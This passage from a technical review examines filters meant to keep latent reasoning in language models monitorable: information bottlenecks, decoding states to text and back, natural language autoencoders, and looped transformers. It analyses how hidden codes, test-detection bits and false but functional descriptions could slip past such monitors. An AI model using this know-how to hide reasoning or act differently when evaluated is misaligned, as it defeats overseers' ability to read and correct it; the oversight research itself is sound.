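Suppose a latent state can take one of 16 positions, all equally likely under $r$. The model uses the position to encode one of eight calculation results and one hidden bit. Each combination has its own position, so the KL term is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. If the model instead picks at random between the two positions for each result, the hidden bit is lost and the term falls to $\log_2 (16/2) = 3$ bits. If it picks at random among all 16, the term falls to zero and the result is lost too.

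With Gaussian states, the penalty works like noise whose strength the model can adjust. A number with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 3.3 bits to the penalty on average, which matches its capacity when the noise has a hundredth of the signal's power. An unneeded number can have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, which adds nothing. Training can therefore keep the useful numbers precise, whereas fixed noise damages every number equally.

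Alemi and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. With a suitable $\beta$, the error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. Errors rose sharply when the channel carried less than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, the minimum for telling ten digits apart. But the best results came at 10 to 100 bits, so a developer who chooses $\beta$ for accuracy alone may let the channel carry far more information than the answer requires.

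The limit also applies only to the average. A state that carries 100 extra bits on one problem in 10,000 adds 0.01 bits to the average KL term. A message that a model sends only in rare circumstances would barely affect the penalty, and measuring the average on ordinary problems would not reveal it.

### Training an encoder to tolerate changed words

*LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a VAE to make latent states less sensitive to wording. It splits each written solution into sentences of about 22 tokens. An encoder turns each sentence into a block of four to six vectors of 512 numbers each, and a frozen language model has to rebuild the sentence from them. While training the encoder, the researchers replace 30% of its input tokens with random ones and add strong noise to the vectors, to teach it to ignore typos and changes of phrasing but keep the meaning.

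Both kinds of disturbance greatly improved accuracy on GSM8K:

| Noise, standard deviation | Accuracy | Tokens replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3% | 0% | 70.2% |
| 1 | 73.4% | 10% | 78.3% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 30% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 79.4% | 50% | 64.0% |
| – | – | 70% | 32.4% |

Noise only hurt Coconut, which had never trained with it. Here, the noise probably spreads each meaning over a wider region, so the model that later produces the states can be slightly off without changing their meaning. Accuracy fell from 84.2% with one sentence per block to 72.0% with three.

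LaDiR is one of the few latent methods that match written reasoning on hard problems. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it averaged 43.5% on seven math tests, against 41.3% for written reasoning and 31.9% for Coconut. On four programming tests with a Qwen model, it averaged 74.5%, against 69.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. In a speed test on MATH, LaDiR's fast setting took about as long as written reasoning and scored about the same, while a setting that scored 1.8 points higher took three times as long.

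However, the encoder is a weak guarantee against hidden content. Unlike paraphrasing, swapping in random words can change a sentence's meaning, since it can turn "three" into "four" or "banana" as easily as into "3". The decoder also has to rebuild the original sentence word for word, so two paraphrases must get different states. Kang and colleagues report almost perfect reconstruction with six vectors, so those vectors must preserve most of the choice of wording. Training would push harder toward paraphrase-invariance if the encoder received one wording and the decoder had to produce another.

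The KL penalty in LaDiR is also tiny, with $\beta = 0.00001$. A block carrying 2,000 bits would add only about 0.014 to the loss, as much as lowering the probability of one correct token from 100% to 98.6%. The noise doesn't impose a firm limit either, because the encoder can make its vectors longer to compensate.

A bigger problem is that the encoder isn't used during reasoning. Instead, a second network produces the blocks by diffusion, refining random noise in repeated steps. This network first learns to imitate the encoder's blocks. In a later stage, it generates its own, and training adjusts them according to whether they lead to the right answer. Without that stage, average accuracy falls from 43.5% to 27.9%. Kang and colleagues credit the stage with reducing the buildup of errors. But the same training could also teach the network to add useful content that the encoder would never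 include and the decoder doesn't show.

The encoder's tolerance for changed words therefore shapes the examples that the second network learns from, but doesn't limit what that network can produce. To impose such a limit, a filter would have to turn each new block into text and pass that text through the encoder again.

### Which bits survive

A bottleneck limits how many bits pass, but not which ones. Under an information penalty, training tends to keep a piece of content if

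$$
\Delta L_{\text{answer}} > \beta\, \Delta I
$$

where $\Delta L_{\text{answer}}$ is how much the content reduces the error in the answer and $\Delta I$ is how many bits it takes up. With $\beta = 0.01$, one extra bit adds 0.01 to the loss. If that bit raises the probability of the correct answer from 80% to 81%, the error falls by 0.018 bits, so training keeps it. If it raises the probability only to 80.5%, the error falls by 0.009 and training drops it. Whether an observer can read the bit makes no difference.

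The penalty tends to remove content that doesn't help the training objective. In the example with 16 positions, scrambling the hidden bit lowers the penalty and leaves the answer unchanged. This is an advantage over fixed noise because the penalty removes arbitrary choices that a model could later use as a code, without anyone having to identify them first. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that latent states may contain noise and spurious correlations as well as reasoning. The penalty would tend to remove the noise but would keep a spurious correlation that helped predict the training answers.

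A narrow channel can preserve hidden content just as it preserves any other equally useful content. This includes unreadable intermediate results. It also includes a bit that records whether the current problem looks like a graded test, if behaving differently on such tests earns a higher reward. A tighter bottleneck could even favor unreadable forms if they take up fewer bits. LSTR has the same limitation despite its different design. Allowing more active directions raises its accuracy, but Wang, Chen and colleagues caution that this setting doesn't determine which operation the model performs.

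A developer can partly answer this criticism by changing the reference distribution. ReGuLaR's reference for each latent state depends on the written sentence $s$ that the state replaces. The KL term then limits a different quantity:

$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z \mid s)\big)\Big] \;\ge\; I(Z;X \mid s)
$$

The right-hand side is the information in the state that the sentence doesn't reveal. The penalty would apply mainly to what a model adds beyond the sentence's content, so this is close to a penalty on hidden content.

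Such a penalty need not reduce accuracy. When Wang, Liu and colleagues removed the KL term, ReGuLaR's average accuracy fell from 45.6% to 13.1%, because the term also trains the model on what its states should contain. However, the experiment doesn't measure how many additional bits remain in the states. The model can still add information if it improves the answer enough to outweigh the penalty. The written sentences are available only during training, so nothing checks the states against them afterward.

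### Reasoning that avoids the channel

A narrow channel protects an overseer only if the reasoning goes through it. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two systems that learn from images of written solutions. In Render-of-Thought, the one of the two that uses continuous states, deleting or randomizing the states lowered accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with states from another problem left accuracy at 42%. The model needed familiar vectors in those positions but hardly used any information in them that was specific to the problem.

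The other system was DLR, which reasons in codes from a list of 10,000. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 53% normally and 51% with its codes deleted. When the team hid the question while the model wrote its answer, accuracy fell to 1%. DLR was answering from the question and making little use of its codes, which may explain why its decoded reasoning about the lemon tree made no sense even though the answer was correct. The small drop in performance from limiting each step to 13.3 bits is therefore much weaker evidence that a model can reason through such a narrow channel.

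Wei and colleagues' own method, CALR, trains the latent states with a separate reader that must answer without seeing the question, so everything specific to the problem has to reach the reader through the states. On GSM8K, CALR scored 63.8% with 32 continuous states, against 37.8% for Render-of-Thought with the same number. An overseer could use a reader like this to make sure that a bottleneck constrains the answer, but the channel would have to be wider because the states must also carry the relevant facts from the question.

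### When a few bits are enough

Even a channel that carries all the reasoning can be too wide for safety, because any channel wide enough for ordinary arithmetic can also trigger a plan that the model has already learned. The 10 bits that convey a whole number from 0 to 1,023 can also select one of 1,024 such plans, and a single bit is enough to trigger one.

A tight limit is more useful against plans the model has to work out as it goes than against prepared ones, because the intermediate results of planning must share space with those needed for the assigned task. At 10 bits per state, six states hold 60 bits, which is far more than enough to select a prepared plan but leaves little room to develop a new one.

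## Decoding a latent state into text and encoding it again

A text paraphraser can't reword a vector, but it can reword a sentence that another network has written to describe the vector. The most literal way to paraphrase a latent state therefore takes three steps:

$$
f(h) = E\big(P(D(h))\big)
$$

A decoder $D$ turns the state into text, a paraphraser $P$ rewords the text, and an encoder $E$ turns the result into a new vector, from which the model continues. In the lawn-mowing problem, $D$ might write "12 / 4 = 3", $P$ might change this to "John cuts the grass three times a year", and $E$ would produce a vector from which the model can calculate the cost in the next step. Even without $P$, the procedure filters the state, because the next step receives only what fits into the text.

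Decoding a state into text gives an overseer more to read than any other filter does. The next step depends on a whole sentence, whereas projecting the state onto its best-matching token leaves one word, and a codebook leaves a number that someone has to interpret. But the sentence helps only if $D$ puts the information the model needs into it, $E$ can recover that information, and $E$ encodes the words with the meaning a person would give them.

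### A model that reasons in sentence vectors

Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, built a version of GPT-2 that can reason with or without decoding its latent states into text between steps. An encoder compresses each sentence of a written solution into one vector, and a decoder turns a vector back into a sentence. A third network, the latent model, predicts the next sentence's vector from the question and the vectors of the earlier sentences. In the continuous mode, the predicted vector becomes the next input, as in Coconut. In the text mode, the decoder turns the predicted vector into a sentence, and the encoder turns that sentence into the next input, so the filter is $E(D(h))$ with no paraphraser.

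They tried several kinds of sentence vector. For semantic vectors, they trained the encoder and decoder to reproduce a sentence exactly, and the pair did so for at least 98.5% of unseen sentences. For contextual vectors, they trained the pair to produce the next sentence from the question and the steps so far, so each vector encodes what should follow. A contrastive variant also pulls each contextual vector toward the semantic vector of the same sentence. In a mixed design, the latent model reads semantic vectors but predicts contextual ones.

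The table gives accuracy in percent, with the continuous mode before each arrow and the text mode after it. Blocksworld is a set of planning puzzles about rearranging seven blocks.

| Sentence vectors | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 86.0 → 83.6 | 27.5 → 28.5 | 29.6 → 38.9 | 30.8 → 32.9 |
| Contextual | 92.6 → 91.4 | 37.0 → 35.2 | 37.4 → 39.0 | 70.5 → 70.0 |
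| Contextual, contrastive | 81.6 → 79.8 | 35.5 → 40.3 | 38.3 → 37.1 | 80.8 → 76.3 |
| Semantic in, contextual out | 85.4 → 83.8 | 33.6 → 34.9 | 29.3 → 40.3 | 52.4 → 67.1 |
| Ordinary written reasoning | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Answer only | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |

With plain contextual vectors, decoding into text and encoding it again changed accuracy by less than 2 points on every test. Across all 16 pairs, the text mode scored higher in half and lower in half, and the largest loss was 4.5 points. The test sets contain between 380 and about 1,300 problems, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Hwang and colleagues report each model's best test-set score across saved checkpoints, which inflates all the numbers somewhat.

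The mixed design's large gains in text mode, 11.0 points on GSM8K and 14.7 on Blocksworld, probably come mostly from correcting a mismatch in the model's inputs rather than from any benefit of words. During training, the latent model always reads vectors that the encoder made from the correct written steps. It still reads encoder vectors in text mode, but in continuous mode it reads its own predictions. In the mixed design, these predictions are contextual vectors, while the model was trained to read semantic ones. Decoding the predictions into text and encoding them again gives the model semantic vectors. This suggests that the filter reduces accuracy only slightly when a model has already learned to work from encoded text.

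The same training makes the experiment a weak test of whether the filter removes hidden content. Coconut's training can teach an early state to store whatever a later step will use. Here, training never feeds the model's own predictions into later steps, so it doesn't reward a prediction for containing more than the decoder needs to write the next sentence. The two modes may have similar scores because the vectors contained little besides the sentence.

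### Robustness and cost of the text route

Hwang and colleagues also tested the contrastive model on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA while adding random noise to each vector with 50% probability. On both tests, accuracy fell more slowly in the text mode, whether the noise was added before decoding or after re-encoding. Accuracy fell more on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA, as expected for problems that depend on exact numbers. Writing out a sentence removes small errors much as choosing a token does, because a noisy vector often still decodes to the same words. It would also erase any hidden message too faint to change the words.

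The decoded sentences are more informative in the text mode than in the continuous mode, where they are only a readout. In one continuous-mode example, a larger GPT-2 is asked why a hungry person would go fishing. One decoded step, "Fishing is a recreational activity that people engage in for fun", supports the wrong option, "have fun", but the model answers "catching fish". Either its vectors carried information that the sentences leave out, or it answered from the question. GPT-4o rated the decoded reasoning as weaker than ordinary written reasoning, most of all in soundness.

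For the contrastive model, the continuous mode used 30% to 62% less computation than written reasoning. On Blocksworld, where a solution has about nine steps, written reasoning took 58.7 billion arithmetic operations per problem, the text mode 52.3 billion and the continuous mode 28.6 billion. Decoding latent states into text and encoding them again thus nearly doubled the computation needed for latent reasoning and eliminated most of the saving over written reasoning.

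The saving that remains comes from attention, the operation in which each new token consults the earlier ones. Suppose a solution has $R$ steps of $L$ tokens each. Leaving aside the question, the number of comparisons grows as

$$
\text{written: } L^2R^2, \qquad \text{through text: } L^2R + R^2, \qquad \text{continuous: } R^2
$$

because the decoder looks only at the sentence it is writing, and the latent model sees one vector per sentence. With $L = 8$ and $R = 9$, these come to 5,184, 657 and 81. Against this, the text mode processes every token twice, once to write it and once to read it back. A GSM8K solution has about 4.3 steps of 6.1 tokens, or 26 tokens, so the detour needs about 52 token computations where written reasoning needs 26. On problems this short, the text mode is likely to cost more than simply writing the reasoning out. A contextual encoder adds to the price, since it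 also rereads the question and the earlier steps each time.

With GPT-2's vocabulary, a GSM8K sentence of 6.1 tokens can carry at most about 95 bits, the same limit as a written step of that length. The text mode therefore gives latent reasoning the same capacity as written reasoning that hasn't been paraphrased. An overseer who wants to remove a code in the wording still has to add a paraphraser, which Hwang and colleagues did not test.

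Their model is also small, and its decoder learned from existing written steps. GPT-4o wrote these steps for CommonsenseQA, and programs can generate them for puzzles. If a model developed its own way of reasoning, there would be no such steps to train a decoder on. Hwang and colleagues observed that larger models were more sensitive to training settings and could fall further behind written reasoning. However, when they paired a medium-sized latent model with the small model's encoder and decoder, it scored 42.2% on GSM8K, against 47.7% for the medium model with written reasoning. This is encouraging for oversight, because an overseer might be able to use a smaller, separately trained translator, much as GPT-3.5 could reword GPT-4's mathematics.

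### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Anthropic developed a way to translate between activations and text for models that never learned to reason in sentence vectors. Activations are the internal vectors that a model computes at each layer and position. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding inside a fixed prompt and describes it in four or five short passages. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one being studied. It takes the description and outputs a vector. Together, the two copies form a natural language autoencoder.

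Training asks only that the rebuilt vector match the original. If $z$ is a description that the verbalizer writes for activation $h$, the loss is

$$
L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2
$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because sampling words breaks the chain of derivatives, so it learns by reinforcement learning with the negative error as its reward.

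This loss does not require readable English, and early versions without preparatory training sometimes drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trains both networks on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of the text leading up to each activation, and then penalizes the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

Their measure of success is the share of variance recovered:

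$$
\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h - \bar h\|^2}
$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, so a system that always outputs $\bar h$ scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The score is 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished autoencoders of three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6).

The error can also be expressed as the angle between the original and the rebuilt vector. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured an average of 22 degrees for a released autoencoder of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.866, or 30 degrees, for a Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder. All these tests used ordinary language models reading ordinary text, and none involved a model that reasons in latent states.

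### Does the model act on the description?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. In one test, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The team replaced every related word in the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt vectors from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model mostly ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

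In another test, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, then adding the resulting difference to the activation, made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect. But the behavior was brittle, and the team could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

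These experiments show that the descriptions have some causal connection to behavior, but they don't test a filter, because they add the edit to the original activation instead of replacing it. The paper's closest test of a filter is a stricter version of the rhyme test, which replaced the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description. On Opus 4.6 this had no effect on the rhyme. On Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan. Replacing a vector can therefore work if the autoencoder is trained at the right layer. The failure on Opus 4.6 may mean that the plan was spread over several tokens or layers, so that a change at this one could have no effect.

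Even the success on Haiku 3.5 involved one vector in one line of verse, and the rebuilt vector was scaled to the length of the original. A filter would have to replace every latent state in a long calculation and give each rebuilt vector a standard length.

### Rewording before rebuilding

If the verbalizer and the reconstructor shared a private code based on word choice, rewording the description would damage the rebuilt vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Each change reduced the recovered variance only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions reduced the recovered variance much more, but those changes also remove content.

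Denamganaï repeated the test with 60 conversations and a rewriter that had not trained with the autoencoder. Denamganaï measured how far each change to the text moved the rebuilt vector, as a fraction of that vector's distance from the vector for a different conversation. A typical rewrite that preserved the meaning moved it by 2.1%, while shuffling the same words moved it by 15.2%. The reconstructor's output therefore depends somewhat on word order but little on the particular words.

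These are the most encouraging results available for a complete filter with a paraphraser in the middle. They show that, on average, rewording adds little to the error that decoding and encoding already cause. However, about 5% of the rewrites moved the vector by more than a quarter of the distance to another conversation's vector, even though a language model that had passed a validation test judged their meaning intact. A person reading the text could not tell which rewrites these were. If each of a model's six latent states had an independent 5% chance of such a shift, 26% of problems would contain at least one.

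Low average damage to reconstruction after rewording also doesn't rule out a small hidden code. A single bit might depend on one word, and changing one word moves the rebuilt vector by only 1.6 degrees, when it is already 22 degrees from the original. A test that measures the drop in overall reconstruction quality after rewording would not detect the loss of that bit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough training pressure would eventually produce hidden codes, though they have not seen any in their finished autoencoders.

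A description can run to nearly 500 tokens, which could carry up to about 8,500 bits. Kuratov and colleagues stored at most 4,866 bits in a single vector of 4,096 numbers. The length limit therefore doesn't guarantee that any information is lost, so the paraphraser has to remove whatever is hidden in the wording. If Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 3 bits per kilobyte applied here, a description of about 2 kilobytes would still hide about 6 bits in its wording after paraphrasing, in addition to whatever its meaning carries.

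### Descriptions that are false but still work

The descriptions often contain invented details. One description of the rhyme prompt included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder is most accurate on broad themes, with about 64% of those claims true, compared with 24% of its claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell which individual claims to trust.

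In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that training on reconstruction can't fix this. Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but a false description can do that as well as a true one. For example, a person told to find "the house with the blue door" could find the right house even if its door is green, as long as it is the only door on the street that anyone would call blue.

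An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in 2026 supports them. Researchers trained two autoencoders in the same way except for the summaries they started from. One began with Claude's sincere attempts to describe each text, and the other with descriptions that Claude had made false on purpose. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the claims in the resulting descriptions were true of the text, giving partial credit:

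| Starting descriptions | Variance recovered, before RL | Variance recovered, after RL | True claims, before RL | True claims, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false descriptions ended up rebuilding activations almost as well as the one that started from sincere descriptions, though almost nothing it wrote was true. Reinforcement learning also made the second autoencoder's descriptions less truthful. For a passage about a strength-training routine that broke off mid-word, the first autoencoder described a book and the second described marketing for rehabilitation equipment. Both correctly quoted the final fragment, "exer".

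That fragment may explain much of the result. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on only the last passage of each description, which is about the final token, it still recovered 0.67 of the variance. The reconstruction may therefore depend mostly on the token the model has just read, and errors in the rest of the description would have little effect on it. This would make the method harder to apply to latent reasoning. A latent state has no token at its position to quote, so the autoencoder would have to describe the contents of the reasoning to score well.

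The false claims might also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use. They would then form a private code based on meaning, which rewording tests can't rule out because they only detect codes that depend on word choice. For example, if "a book about exercise" reliably stands for a training routine, a paraphraser will reword the claim but keep its false meaning, and the reconstructor will still recover the right vector, as it would from the French translation.

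In two further experiments from the same project, training did remove unwanted content. The researchers first had Claude end every starting description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 rounds, 12% of the total. When they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, only 0.6% of descriptions still contained it after 200 rounds. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and words about Carthage took up space without helping reconstruction. Training thus removes content that is useless for reconstruction, but it doesn't remove claims just because they are false. All these experiments used a small, dated model with a fifth of the usual training documents. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder makes true claims far more often, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models.

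### One changed claim

A filter for arithmetic has to preserve exact details, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Denamganaï took true descriptions and changed one claim in each, for example "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor then built a vector from each version. In a test of 35 conversations, the vector from the original description was closer to the real activation only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. It was closer than vectors from descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. On average, falsifying one claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

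If latent states behaved the same way, changing "three cuts" to "four cuts" in the description would barely change the rebuilt vector, and the next step might multiply by the wrong number. An overseer who deleted "the user won't notice the flaw" from a description might likewise leave the rebuilt state almost unchanged. The rhyme experiment worked partly because the team edited every mention of the rabbit and then amplified the difference.

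Denamganaï suggests training the autoencoder with an added term that rewards it for separating true descriptions from closely matched false ones. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained with a language model as a judge, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they confined it to the last 50 rounds. The descriptions then became considerably more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. But the judge could check only claims about the text that the model being described had processed. The claims that matter for a latent state concern intermediate results and intentions, and the judge has no text to check those against.

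Bazzani and Mossing also found a conflict between rebuilding an activation and explaining it. They told Qwen3-8B to answer math problems immediately, took an activation just before the answer, and checked whether its description mentioned a plausible method, such as a particular theorem. The descriptions became more likely to do so early in training and then less likely, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that content useful for rebuilding a vector may displace content useful for an audit. A filter needs very good reconstruction, so pushing for it could make the text less informative to the overseer.

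### Present use in audits

Natural language autoencoders already work well enough as readouts for Anthropic to use them in audits before it releases a model. An investigator reads a limited number of descriptions and looks for leads to follow up. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions for Opus 4.6 contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning. When early versions of the same model answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions led investigators to faulty training data.

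Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled test, in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor had no access to the training data that had caused this motivation. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it. Anthropic reads the autoencoder's descriptions for recurring themes and checks important findings by other methods. This procedure can tolerate many false details because the model continues with its original activations and does not use the descriptions.

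### What a filter would need

To work as a filter, the same system would have to preserve every intermediate result the model needs. Nobody has measured the accuracy of a latent reasoner that continues from rebuilt states, but the earlier noise experiments allow a rough guess. An angle of 22 to 30 degrees corresponds to an error with 16% to 33% of the signal's power. This range lies between two of the noise levels at which Wang, Vu and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K, so if reconstruction errors acted like random noise, the filter might lower Coconut's accuracy by 1 to 6 points. The actual drop could be much larger because these errors are not random. A number left out of the description is lost completely, and the evidence from changing single claims suggests that the rebuilt vector conveys exact details worst.

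Better reconstruction would reduce this drawback but also weaken the filter. The training loss rewards the autoencoder for preserving anything that contributes to the activation, whether or not an overseer would approve of it. A perfect autoencoder would return exactly the vector it received, including any hidden content. The overseer would then benefit only from the paraphraser, which can remove codes in the wording, and from reading the text, which helps only if the text is true. To make the filter discard hidden content, a developer would have to reward the autoencoder for rebuilding a state that supports the task or gives a listener the right beliefs about it, rather than one that matches the original.

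The filter also has to keep working while the model changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder trained for one model recovers nearly as much variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. Training a latent reasoner with the filter in place would change the model much more. A fixed translator couldn't learn a code together with the model, but the model could still learn by trial and error which states produce useful descriptions. Retraining the translator along with the model would keep it accurate, but could let the two develop private conventions.

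### The price of a text step

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a readout takes about 500 generated tokens per activation, and they consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A filter can't skip any latent state it is supposed to control. For the six states of a typical Coconut run, it would generate about 3,000 tokens of description, roughly 120 times as many as written reasoning uses on GSM8K. At the speed Hao and colleagues measured for written reasoning with GPT-2, this would take about 31 seconds per problem. Training also takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors to raise the recovered variance from 0.38 to 0.71.

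Shorter descriptions are the obvious remedy, and the sentences in Hwang and colleagues' model average only 6 to 11 tokens. How short they must be depends on how much writing a latent state replaces. Suppose each state stands for $m$ written tokens and its description has $n$. If writing a token takes time $t$ and rewording one takes time $t_P$, the filter is faster than written reasoning only when

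$$
n\,(t + t_P) < m\,t
$$

This leaves out the time to read the text back, which is short because a transformer can read many tokens at once. If the rewriter is twice as fast as the model, $n$ must be less than two-thirds of $m$, so a state that replaces 16 written tokens could have a description of at most 10 tokens. But if 10 tokens were enough to convey the step, the model could have written them itself, and the developer would have had little reason to use a latent state.

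Bazzani and Mossing average several activations before describing them, which reduces the compute needed for long audits. This would not help a filter, which has to return a separate vector for each step. Hwang and colleagues suggest a compromise that would help, in which the model reasons in vectors most of the time and passes through text only at important points. If one step in five goes through text, decoding takes four-fifths less compute. The model could then hide an intermediate result in its vectors for up to four steps. To keep it any longer, the model would have to get it through a readable sentence, unless the key-value cache carries it past that sentence.

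## Filters for looped layers and key-value caches

The filters so far act on a single vector that the model passes from one reasoning step to the next, but two common designs pass many vectors. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and it carries a separate vector for every token in the text from each run to the next. Even an ordinary model that reasons in words stores vectors from every layer at every token in its key-value cache, and it reads them whenever it writes a new token. Hidden content can pass through any of these routes that a filter misses.

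### Running the same layers again

Geiping and colleagues (2025) built Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters and three groups of layers. The opening layers $P$ turn the text $x$ into vectors $e$. The middle layers $R$ then run $r$ times, and the closing layers $C$ turn the result into scores $p$ for the next token:

$$
e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)
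$$

The state $s_i$ holds one vector per token. It starts as random numbers, and the loop receives $e$ again on every pass, so every pass uses the question. The three groups have two, four and two layers. With 32 loops, a token therefore goes through 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight.

In training, Huginn's loop count varied at random around an average of 32 and very rarely reached 64, yet the finished model could make use of 64. Later models use fewer loops. Ouro (2025) uses four, and Loopie (2026), which has 20 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion per token, uses two. More loops don't always help. Fu and colleagues (2026) found that plain looping in a 318-million-parameter model began to do harm somewhere between three and six loops and broke down at nine.

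### Astra and the worry about more loops

Looping, also called recurrent depth, became controversial in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the new model's better performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses looping. But Pachocki said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

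Several critics worried less about Astra than about what would follow it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki in reply that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. They have a reason to, since looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power in studies Kahn mentions.

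The loop count is also easy to raise. Making an ordinary transformer ten times as deep requires training a new and more expensive model. With a looped model, Huginn's 64 loops suggest that a company could do most of the training at a low count and then raise it. This is less alarming because large models don't seem to be using more loops each year, given that Loopie uses only two.

Even a factor of two in depth may matter. Gould and colleagues (2026) estimated from open models that the length of the tasks a model can do without written reasoning tends to double when the number of layers grows 1.3 times. At that rate, twice the depth would make those tasks about six times as long. The estimate is rough, though, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. In an informal test on chains of arithmetic with no written reasoning, Astra handled chains about three times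 as long as any other model tested. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to oversee AI systems, notes that Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than OpenAI's earlier models. It considers greater depth a plausible but unestablished cause.

A filter between loops would address only part of the problem, because models are also getting better at unwritten reasoning within their ordinary layers. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI measured what models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought says. Besides architectural changes, lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better next-token prediction, improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measurements imperfect proxies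 for monitorability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by a forum author writing as draganover, also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

### A filter between loops

The filter would go between one pass and the next:

$$
s_i = R\big(e, f(s_{i-1})\big)
$$

Suppose $f$ rounds each vector to one of 1,024 codebook entries. In Coconut, this would limit the whole handover to 10 bits. In a looped transformer, the limit applies to each token's vector separately, and attention lets every token draw on the ones before it. In a 500-token text, up to 5,000 bits can pass from one loop to the next, as much as 300 written tokens can carry. To keep the total near that of a single written token, the filter would have to remove all information from most of the vectors.

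Such a severe filter wouldn't necessarily break the model, because Huginn learns to start from random numbers. If the filter replaced the state with noise after loop 10 of 32, the model would lose the results of the first 10 loops but could start again from the question in the remaining 22. Erasing the state after every loop would reduce the model's effective depth to one loop, as if looping were switched off. How much a milder filter would reduce accuracy is an open question.

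Projecting each vector onto its best-matching token would turn the loops into a kind of written reasoning, with one token per loop at each position. This takes more compute in Huginn than in Coconut because the filter has to run Huginn's two closing layers to find the best match. Each loop has only four layers, so the filter adds 50% more computation, plus the scoring of the vocabulary.

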